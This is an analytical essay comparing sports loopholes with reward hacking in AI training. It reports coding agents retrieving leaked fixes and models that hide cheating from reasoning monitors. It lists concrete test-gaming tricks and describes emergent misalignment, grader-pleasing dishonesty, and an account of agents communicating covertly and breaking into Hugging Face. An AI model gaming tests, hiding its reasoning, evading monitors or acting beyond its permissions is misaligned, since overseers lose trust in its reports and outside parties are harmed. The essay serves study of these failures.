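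Suppose the top three clubs in a league qualify for Europe's main competition, and the cup winner qualifies for a lesser one. If the cup winner also finishes in the top three, its place in the lesser competition passes to the beaten finalist. On the last day of the season, the cup winner plays the beaten finalist and must win to finish third. The beaten finalist is too far behind to reach the top three.

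| Result for the beaten finalist | Cup winner's league position | Who gets the cup place |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Fourth | The cup winner |
| Loses | Third | The beaten finalist |

The beaten finalist therefore wants to lose. A fine might deter it, but the incentive would remain. Giving the spare place to the next club in the league removes the incentive, because the beaten finalist no longer gains from the cup winner's success. UEFA made this change from the 2015/16 season.

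Allen Vong, in *Strategic Manipulation in Tournament Games* (2017), studied multi-stage competitions in which the best players in each group advance. He found that the incentive to lose deliberately can be ruled out only if a single player advances from each group. When two advance, a strong player who is sure to qualify may be able to lose a match to influence who else advances or which opponent comes next. Olympic badminton still let two pairs advance from each group after its 2012 scandal, so by Vong's result the new format could not rule out deliberate losing.

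Under the theorem, some set of circumstances will reward losing, but those circumstances may be rare. Organizers often accept the risk because advancing only the group winner can leave a team with nothing to play for after an early defeat, and it gives organizers fewer matches to sell.

### Closed, displaced or tolerated

| Loophole | Opened | First used | Copied | Closed | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
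| Avery's screen | Before 2008 | 13 April 2008 | No known case | 14 April 2008 | Closed for good |
| Patriots' receiver formation | Before 2015 | 10 January 2015 | No known NFL case | March 2015 | Closed for good |
| Leaping to stop kicks | Before 2015 | 2015 season | By 2016 | March 2017 | Closed for good |
| Polyurethane swimsuits | Before 2008 | February 2008 | 2009 | January 2010 | Closed for good |
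| Rough-tailed javelins | April 1986 | By 1990 | 1990–91 | End of 1991 | Closed for good |
| Flexible wings | With the first load tests | By 2010 | Soon afterwards | Tests tightened in 2010, 2021 and 2025 | Displaced |
| Losing for draft picks | 1966 | By 1984 | Widely after 2013 | Partly, in 1985, 2019 and 2027 | Displaced |
| Three-point shooting | 1979 | 1979, rarely | Mid-2010s | Never | Tolerated |
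| Tush push | 2005 | 2022 | 2023 | Ban failed in May 2025 | Tolerated |
| Scoreboard illusion | Unknown | Before 2024 | November 2026, in college football | September 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Kicking out of bounds from the 50 | 2024 | November 2025 | No known case | 2026 season | Too early to tell |
| Hot compression ratio | January 2026 | Early 2026 | Unclear | June 2026 | Too early to tell |

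How quickly a governing body acted doesn't explain which rule changes lasted. The FIA reacted to Red Bull's rear wing within weeks, and flexible wings were back in dispute three years later. Athletics took more than five years to ban rough-tailed javelins, but the ban held.

Most of the rule changes that lasted banned something an official could check directly. A referee can see where an ineligible player lines up, and an inspector can see that a suit isn't made of cloth. These bans also left competitors without a good substitute, so they went back to ordinary play. Baseball's pitch clock has held up better than its limits on fielders for much the same reasons.

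Displacement happened where officials checked a proxy for what they cared about. FIA inspectors measure a wing under a fixed load, but they want to control its shape at 300 kilometres an hour. NBA officials can count defeats, but a deliberate defeat counts the same as an honest one. In both cases the reward also remained after the rules changed, because the NBA can't remove it without giving up on helping weak clubs and the FIA can't stop rewarding fast cars.

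The 1986 javelin rule fixed the balance but left the surface free, so manufacturers changed that instead, until the 1991 rule dealt with it. A javelin has few other properties that a manufacturer can change, so the federation could regulate nearly all the important ones. A Formula 1 car, by contrast, has thousands of parts, and each can respond differently to speed and heat.

Leagues left tactics alone when enough people accepted them. A majority of NFL clubs wanted to ban the tush push, but they fell short of the votes the league requires for a rule change. The NBA set out to encourage three-point shooting, and there is no agreed figure for how much is too much.

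### The cases people remember

All of these cases are famous, so the table can't show how often repairs succeed. People are more likely to remember a loophole that decided a playoff game or produced a banned world record than a dull repair that worked, and they never hear about loopholes that competitors kept secret. For example, the scoreboard illusion would be missing from the table if Paganetti had said nothing.

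Relying on famous cases also distorts the dates. "First used" often means the first time someone complained, so the real interval may be longer. "Closed for good" means only that no successor has become well known so far. A rule with a 5 percent chance of failing each year would still have a 57 percent chance of lasting eleven years, about as long as the Patriots' formation has been illegal. Ricou's wider sample doesn't settle how long rules last, because it covers only whether they worked. A fair estimate would need a list of every change that a few leagues made over several decades, including the obscure ones.

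## How quickly AI systems find the next loophole

AI training can leave much better records than sport. A league may never learn when a club first thought of a trick, but a developer can save every attempt and find the first one in which an exploit worked. So we can sometimes date when an AI system found a loophole, when someone noticed and when the developer closed it, and see what the system tried next.

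### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Players could drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned nothing for this unless it helped them hide or seek.

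| Episodes played | What the players had learned |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to reach the fort |
| Later | Hiders try to lock every spare box first |

Box riding exploited the simulation's physics, which let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor. A seeker could stand on a box, hold on to it and push itself and the box towards the fort. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. They had predicted the forts, according to Quanta Magazine, but not the box riding.

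The seekers needed about 270 million more episodes to get around the locked ramps. One run completed 132 million episodes in 34 hours, and at that speed 380 million would take about four days. The NBA plays 1,230 regular-season games a year, so it would need about 300,000 years to play 380 million.

The hiders responded to the exploit themselves, much as NFL kicking teams had started learning to block the leaper. Their defence was incomplete because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues doubted that a seventh stage would follow, since the simulated arena, like a javelin and unlike a Formula 1 car, offered only so many possibilities.

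Box riding was one of several exploits. Hiders also learned to run out of the arena behind boxes, and the players took advantage of small errors in the simulated physics. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

### Coding agents and leaked answers

A coding agent shouldn't need millions of attempts to find a shortcut, because it already knows how software projects store their history and where developers publish their code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from an agent the Qwen Team trained on bugs from public projects. Before training, the team removed the known links to the projects' later versions, which contained the real fixes.

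Later in training, as the agent became more capable, it began trying to reconnect its copy of the project to the public original or to download the original's history. The Qwen Team believed that nobody had reported this before. The team blocked any command that contained both a project's web address and the name of a common download tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. It could not cut off the network entirely because the agent needed it to install packages and read documentation. After reading records of the agent's attempts, the team concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the cheating.

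That conclusion covers only tricks a reader would recognize. The block also matches words, so a command that did the same thing in different words could get past it. *The Verification Horizon* describes a later training run in which the Qwen Team still found agents retrieving ready-made solutions.

The agent that the team used to build the training tasks also sometimes satisfied the checks on its work only superficially, leaving a verifier that didn't work. The team had to detect and discard those tasks.

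*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of displacement after a partial fix. The researchers delete a feature from a real project and ask an agent to restore it. In early experiments they hid the versions that contained the original code, but agents kept exploiting the rest of the project's version history. Developers usually build a feature over many versions, so hiding a few leaves plenty to copy. The researchers eventually removed the entire history.

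In the same study, agents with access to both the history and the network retrieved the original code in 16 percent of 5,174 runs, although the prompt prohibited it. The runs covered 26 combinations of model and agent software, and one model retrieved the code in 40 percent of its runs. Most of the agents that retrieved it looked in the project's history, but some found a published copy of the project among the software installed on the machine, including the packages that the agent's own program relied on. Blocking only the history and the network would have left those copies accessible.

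### Two audits of the same model

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix bugs in SWE-bench Pro. Cursor did not tell the auditor which attempts had passed. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed the project histories and limited network access to approved package sources. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

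These figures suggest that the model often copied repairs it could have written itself. If 63 percent of its successes relied on retrieval, it retrieved a repair for about 55 percent of all tasks. But its score fell by only 14 points when retrieval became much harder, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

The maintainers of SWE-bench had already closed part of this loophole by removing later versions from the project histories, but Cursor was using copies made before that repair. Unlike a new NFL rule, which binds every club on the same day, a repair to a shared set of tasks protects only the developers who download it.

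*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what models do when there is no answer to find. Eight models and a baseline, again Claude Opus 4.8, each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large projects such as Linux. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions and let the agents read files but not change them. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway. Most began with legitimate attempts and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history, then in its underlying storage and finally across the rest of the disk.

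Attempts to cheat tended to be more common on harder tasks. The only two tasks with no attempts were among the simplest: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for an image format. In one run, a model tried to download the repair, checked whether the connection had really failed, looked for later versions of the project, and then worked out the repair by itself. The hardened environment prevented these attempts to cheat from succeeding.

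Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since different models issued similar sequences of commands, but Gui did not train any models and so could not test it. Some of the searches may also have been legitimate. On one task, the models had to repair a faulty build system, and Gui accepts that looking through the installed packages was probably part of the repair.

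That was the only task on which Gui's method flagged Claude Opus 4.8, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer cheat in this way. Cursor's audit of the same model suggests the opposite, but the tests differed. Models could access the answers in Cursor's tasks but not in Gui's, and Gui asked for a plan instead of a finished repair. Gui also counted an ordinary look through the full history as honest work. Jain adds that models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. A developer who tests a model in one setup may therefore learn little about how it will behave in another.

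### How a rare trick takes over

After a system first finds a loophole, it still has to learn to exploit it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that planted loopholes in four training environments and counted the steps before each exploit became a model's usual strategy. In one environment, where models graded their own answers and faced occasional audits, the models discovered by chance that claiming to be right earned reward, and then did it more. In another, a formula scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text. Gaming that score earned reward from the start, so the models did not have to discover the exploit first.

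In the inoculation experiments, Qwen3-4B went from cheating in 0.09 percent of its answers to cheating routinely within about 100 training steps. Suppose the odds of cheating grew by the same factor at every step, and the model was cheating in half of its answers by step 100. It would then have cheated in about 3 percent of its answers at step 50 and 15 percent at step 75. Someone who read 20 random answers from step 50 would have a 55 percent chance of seeing no cheating.

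Models can also pick up the habit of cheating without any training, if they remember earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, three models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row, with the answer in a hidden file. They often played several games before first opening the file, but after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never opened it.

### The Hugging Face incident

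OpenAI's agents went through a cycle of misuse, repair and renewed misuse in the summer of 2026, before and during their break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training first misuses an internal system to leave a message for others |
| Late May | One OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
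| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents causes an outage |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI closes a known weakness, rebuilds the system and resumes its tests |
| By 8 July | Agents have found a new way to communicate and to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

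Rogero writes that the misuse went on for over two months before OpenAI knew. By OpenAI's dates, the outage came 53 days after the first message, and one team had seen part of the problem within about two weeks. But the people who handled the outage in July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They repaired the system without addressing why the agents kept returning to it, and agents found a new route within three days.

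Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill had a general way to cheat on it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent came from those 198.

The agents spent the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some had read a public description of the test, so they expected a check on how they had reached each answer. The outside investigators told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. A rule-maker who looked only for gaps in its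 actual rules would not have predicted the break-in, because the agents were trying to get around a rule that OpenAI wasn't using.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI tested this in hindsight, after using the incident to improve the monitors, but the result still suggests that it was slow to notice largely because it had not been monitoring the tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

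OpenAI also says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, Forlini reports. This is reassuring about how OpenAI handles known hacks, but the claim doesn't cover hacks that nobody has noticed.

### Why cheating is harder to notice than in sport

When Sean Avery waved his stick in a goalkeeper's face, the opposing team, the referees and a television audience saw it. An AI system in training usually has no opponent with a reason to complain, and its cheating raises its score, which looks like progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor's ordinary setup, but only 6.0 points more in the restricted setup, which limited access to the answers.

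Developers have an advantage over leagues because they can often read a model's reasoning. Rogero reproduces notes in which OpenAI's models wrote out plans to make a check always succeed. In a separate benchmark that Rogero cites, models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes, although they often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues showed that a model penalized whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can learn to hide the plan and keep cheating. Using these penalties to close one loophole can therefore make the next one harder to notice. A league would face the same problem if it fined clubs for discussing tricks in their team meetings and then relied on the minutes to find new tricks.

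A model's reasoning can also fail to reveal cheating even when nobody has penalized the reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers used documents written for the purpose to teach four small open models three ways to fool a testing program. They then trained the models with RL on programming problems, rewarding them for passing the tests. They counted a program as cheating if it used one of the three tricks and passed the ordinary tests but failed a stricter checker. The two Qwen models left the trick out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of these cases. The Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly 100 percent, mostly by omission. This may not be deliberate concealment, since small models may just write poor explanations, but a monitor reading the reasoning would miss the cheating either way.

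The tricks also spread to other models, much as clubs copy one another. The researchers gave models ten programs that had passed their tests, all written by a cheating teammate, and asked them to solve different problems. When the teammate's trick used a configuration file that looked like part of an ordinary test setup, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. A cruder trick, which ended the test program early, spread to only 19 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's programs.

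When Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed the cruder trick along a chain on hard problems, they justified it more often and more persuasively, so a reviewer who joined late would have seen a better excuse than one who saw the original. Having the coding agent or a separate verifier review the code reduced the cheating, but verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions.

### A simple model of the race

Suppose an optimizer needs time $F$ to find a new loophole after each fix, and the rule-maker needs time $C$ to notice the loophole and close it. If the optimizer exploits the loophole until the fix and then starts searching again, the share of time during which a loophole is in use is

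$$\frac{C}{F+C}$$

This is only an illustration, since real loopholes overlap and vary in how much harm they do.

In the NFL, for example, about 30 weeks of play passed between the introduction of the new kickoff in 2024 and the Cowboys' deliberate kick out of bounds in November 2025, counting 18 weeks per season and ignoring the playoffs. About six weeks of that season remained, and the clubs closed the loophole before the next one. In a hypothetical training run, a system finds an exploit after 200 steps, and the developer takes another 100 steps to notice and fix it. In OpenAI's July tests, the agents took about three days to find a new route, and the alert came 11 days later, before any complete repair.

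| | $F$ | $C$ | Share of time in use | Share if $F$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL kickoff | 30 weeks | 6 weeks | 17% | 29% |
| Invented training run | 200 steps | 100 steps | 33% | 50% |
| OpenAI's July tests | 3 days | 11 days | 79% | 88% |

Halving $F$ matters most for a rule-maker who is usually ahead. The NFL's share rises by nearly three-quarters, while OpenAI's is already too high to rise much. If the optimizer searches twice as fast, the rule-maker must also notice and repair loopholes twice as fast to keep the share the same. For OpenAI in July, speeding up its own response would have helped much more than slowing the agents' search. Cutting $C$ from 11 days to one would have reduced the share from 79 to 25 percent, while doubling $F$ to six days would have reduced it only to 65 percent.

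A league also benefits from its off-season. The clubs had months to discuss the kickoff while nobody was playing, so the delay didn't disrupt any games. An AI developer can get the same benefit by pausing a training run. A developer that notices the cheating can also go back to a version of the system saved before the exploit appeared, which wastes some computing time but leaves no trace of the cheating in the final system.

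$F$ will not stay constant either. It may fall, since IBM Research reports that models that have learned one exploit can discover others more quickly. It may instead rise if the environment is small and the developer has closed most of its loopholes, as Baker and colleagues expected of their arena. A rise is less likely for a coding agent with a network connection, because it has much more left to try.

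### Do more capable systems game more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems search harder for loopholes. If they always did, $F$ would shrink with every new model. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, restricting access to the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 0.3 points at its highest effort setting, but it lowered Opus 4.7's by 4.3 points and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. OpenAI's models showed no such trend, with GPT-5.4 losing 3.8 points and the newer GPT-5.5 losing 3.4.

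Rogero collects other results that disagree. On the benchmark ImpossibleBench, more capable models cheated more, except among Claude models, which are the ones that got worse in Cursor's tests. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models gamed less overall. However, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested in the same way.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* shows almost no relationship between how often a model won without cheating and how often it cheated. The correlation across its twelve models is about 0.3, and it falls below 0.1 without the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often without cheating, and it cheated in 9.5 percent of its series of games. Grok 4.1 Fast won less often and cheated in 28.5 percent. The experiments with cheating teammates also show a difference between being able to cheat and being willing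 to. GPT-5.5 could certainly have copied the tricks but almost never did, and the newer Claude Opus 5 copied the configuration-file trick in 17 percent of its programs, far less than Opus 4.7.

The disagreement may arise partly because a more capable system is better at finding exploits but has less need of them. The numbers below are invented and apply to a system that cheats only when it cannot do the task honestly.

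| System | Tasks it cannot do honestly | Chance of finding an exploit on those tasks | Tasks it games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Stronger | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Strongest | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

On a fixed set of tasks, gaming first rises with ability and then falls. Cursor's audit suggests that models also cheat when they don't need to, so the fall may be smaller in practice. It may also be temporary. Rogero cites evidence that models can behave well on standard tasks but start cheating again on harder versions, and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

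Developers keep making the tasks harder because a system learns little from tasks it always solves. Gui found the cheating in the records while looking for tasks that models solve only some of the time, which are the most useful for training.

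## Whether gaming carries over from one environment to another

A club joins a league already wanting to win, and a rule change doesn't alter that. When the NFL outlawed the Patriots' receiver formation, the Patriots lost one trick but didn't otherwise change. The comparison with sport is weakest here, because in reinforcement learning, training in an environment shapes the model itself. Each rewarded attempt adjusts parameters that also affect the model's behavior in other environments. A loophole left open in training may teach the model a habit of cheating, and closing the loophole later may not remove the habit.

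Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model cheats with probability $p$, which depends on a general inclination $g$ and a part $c$ that belongs to the particular setting:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = g + c$$

At first the sum is −5 everywhere, so the model cheats in 0.7 percent of attempts. Training in a coding environment that rewards cheating then raises $g$ by 3 and the coding part of $c$ by 4. The model now cheats in 88 percent of coding attempts and in 12 percent of attempts elsewhere, although nobody rewarded it for cheating there. If later training on polite conversation lowers $g$ by 3, the model appears fixed in conversation, where it cheats in 0.7 percent of attempts, but it still cheats in 27 percent of coding attempts.

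Researchers disagree about whether real models have much of a general inclination to game. Wang and colleagues argue that they do, because rewarded shortcuts teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

### Cheating in new places

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether gaming carries over by giving models they had trained on number puzzles ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models saw up to three test cases for each problem. Another model then judged which of the programs that passed those tests had done so by cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing programs judged to be cheating rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after imitation and RL on the puzzles. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4 to 41 percent.

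The technique changed between the two settings. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test file, but on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues take this to suggest that the models carried over a readiness to cheat rather than a particular trick. The judge's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human readers, but labeling errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

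*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that gaming also carried over between less similar tasks. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or flattering users, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. Training it on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found much less carry-over in some models. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds, and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent. Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent, so it had become able to cheat in new ways but not much more inclined to do so.

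EleutherAI also tried to use RL to teach smaller Qwen 3 models to hack, but the models learned very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the task that contained errors but passed a weak test.

These results may fit with those of Khalifa and colleagues, whose Qwen3-8B also cheated in only 3 percent of its HumanEval solutions after imitating examples. Its rate reached 17 percent only after RL, whereas EleutherAI measured carry-over after imitation alone. Perhaps a Qwen 3 model learns the tricks through imitation but starts using them unasked only after RL has rewarded them.

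In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave reward a larger role. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied, hackable coding environments without telling the models that hacks existed. One hack GPT-OSS learned was to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success.

Both models then tried to hack more often in unfamiliar environments. In one, the researchers expected the model to speed up a calculation by taking extra processors, but it instead computed the answers before the timer started. However, the models often gave up after trying one exploit, or never opened a file that would have shown them how to score. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned hacking techniques and a mild inclination to use them, but had little general drive to find loopholes. They caution that nearly all their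 environments involved software and that longer training might have produced a stronger drive.

### From cheating to worse behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that cheating could lead to much worse behaviour. They trained versions of Claude in coding environments from Anthropic's real training. Claude seldom discovered the hacks on its own, so the researchers taught it about them, either through hints in the prompt or by first training it on invented documents about the hacks. They then used RL to reward programs that passed the tests.

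Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction from the UK AI Security Institute, describe the three hacks:

- The program returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- The program exits with a success code before the tests have checked anything.
- The program adds a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

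The Claude models that learned to reward-hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Rogero adds deception and disrupting monitors. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader kinds. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from the text they are first trained on, so rewarding cheating strengthens the bad character too.

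The remedies they tried worked to different degrees, according to Yudelson and Ivanov and to *Conditional misalignment*:

| Remedy | Effect on the wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Preventing the hacking | Effective |
| Safety training on chat-like prompts | None left in chat-like tests, but up to 70% remained when the model worked as an agent |
| More varied safety training | Effective |
| Inoculation prompting, which permits the hacking during training | Cut it by 75–90%, although the models still hacked |

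Inoculation worked when the prompt included the permission while the model made its attempts. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished attempts and trained a model to imitate them, the wider misbehaviour remained, especially in agentic tests.

Other groups have had trouble reproducing the wider misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues trained open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families and compared them with controls that went through the same RL with the hacks disabled. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In one test, a model could fabricate a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its role. The most affected Olmo models did this in 18 to 27 percent of trials, and one that had learned the hacks from documents in 65 percent. On most other tests the rates were a few percent, and GPT-OSS-120b barely differed from its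 control when it trained with hints alone.

One of the controls drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so training on coding may do some harm even without any hacking. The reproduction provides little evidence about inoculation. A prompt that asked for hacking gave the highest average misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a reply to a reader that the results were too noisy to mean much.

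Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour on the same kinds of test. They even tried to provoke it with a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe, so that the model would have to defy its instructions to earn reward. The model still hacked, but its other behaviour did not get worse. Both of their models do become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that training on documents about hacking leads a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, and their models had not been trained on such documents.

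That can't be the whole explanation. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using hints in the prompt and no documents. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and trained a control in a repaired environment that blocked the hacks. They scored misbehaviour as the average of ten measures, including one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Misbehaviour rose as hacking became prevalent, and the five runs ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

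Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to expose weaknesses for developers to fix. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. But after the same RL, it was more misaligned than the models not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. It also learned to hack sooner.

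The documents had made the model more willing to disrupt the monitor before RL began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out that test. They used one model and one environment, and a larger set of documents might work better. Still, anyone who hopes to change a model before RL should not rely on its stated beliefs.

### A model that follows its grader

A model can also learn to please its grader, which does no visible harm while the grader rewards the right behaviour. In the same way, an employee who wants to please the boss may act just like one who cares about the work until the boss asks for something foolish. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these two motives apart in AI models.

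They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy writes in the style its grader likes, and $R_2$ how often the second copy uses that same style, which its own grader dislikes. The model's tendency to follow the grader is

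$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A model that ignores both preferences scores zero, and one that follows its leaders scores below zero. Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during an RL run that trained for ability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed little over the run.

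The same thing happened in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing and the leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to the published rates.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | $\Delta$ |
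|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on which it predicted would score well. A developer who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would see the 9 percent figure.

Training that rewarded tampering with tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in GPT-OSS-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour in versions of the same two models that had learned to hack, so a model can adapt much more to its grader without becoming malicious in general.

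The o3 result comes from a single run, with no comparison run under a flawless grader. The tendency may come from RL itself, since predicting the grader's judgment increases reward even when the grader is right. In that case, closing every loophole would not prevent it. Leagues can tolerate clubs that care only about what the referee will call, because every match has a referee, but AI developers want their models to behave well even when nobody is grading them.

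### Repairing a model after the exploit has paid

A developer who finds bad examples in the training data can delete them and train again, but deleting only some of them may not help. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B was trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and 605 harmless examples. Its hacking score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Deleting 151 of the hacking demonstrations and training again produced practically the same score.

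Khalifa and colleagues found something similar when they varied the share of cheating examples in a set of 2,000. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating on about 80 percent of puzzles whether the share was 5, 10 or 20 percent, and a smaller share only delayed the cheating. Two other small models, however, cheated less at 5 percent. The researchers' earlier success with filtering came from removing every cheating example.

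Another option is to train the affected model further on good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* tested this on GPT-4o after teaching it to write insecure code, which is a different fault from reward hacking. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, only 0.1 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.41 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code training. Both rates are low, so the further training largely worked.

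Mixing the good and bad examples hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the Python prompt raised this to 22.3 percent. In another experiment, models learned from recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. One of them gave misaligned answers to 8.7 percent of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. A developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the data probably wouldn't think to test questions about fishing.

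Inoculation also leaves triggers, though they may be weaker in RL than in imitation. After GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, as models do in RL, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned behaviour in 11.6 percent of its answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the trigger. But all of these experiments used supervised training, so the percentages may not carry over to RL.

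Penalties in one environment can also reduce gaming in others. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, larger penalties on the number puzzles cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 percent, which was still five times the original 3 percent.

Finally, the developer can patch the environment and carry on. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) did this repeatedly in simulated systems of rules, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. The models kept finding loopholes over 100 rounds, and many later exploits used the same mechanism as earlier ones while appearing to follow the wording of the patches more closely. This could be a learned habit, or it could be because many of the patches blocked only the visible form of an exploit. Either explanation could also account for how quickly OpenAI's agents found a new route in July 2026.

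*MiMo-V2.6* reports that when early versions of the model tended to hack, Xiaomi's team repaired the environments and also made training examples from those cases, which it used at an earlier stage of training. The rate of confirmed hacks was low afterward, but because the team took both measures, we can't tell which did more.

### Would the same repair work as well later?

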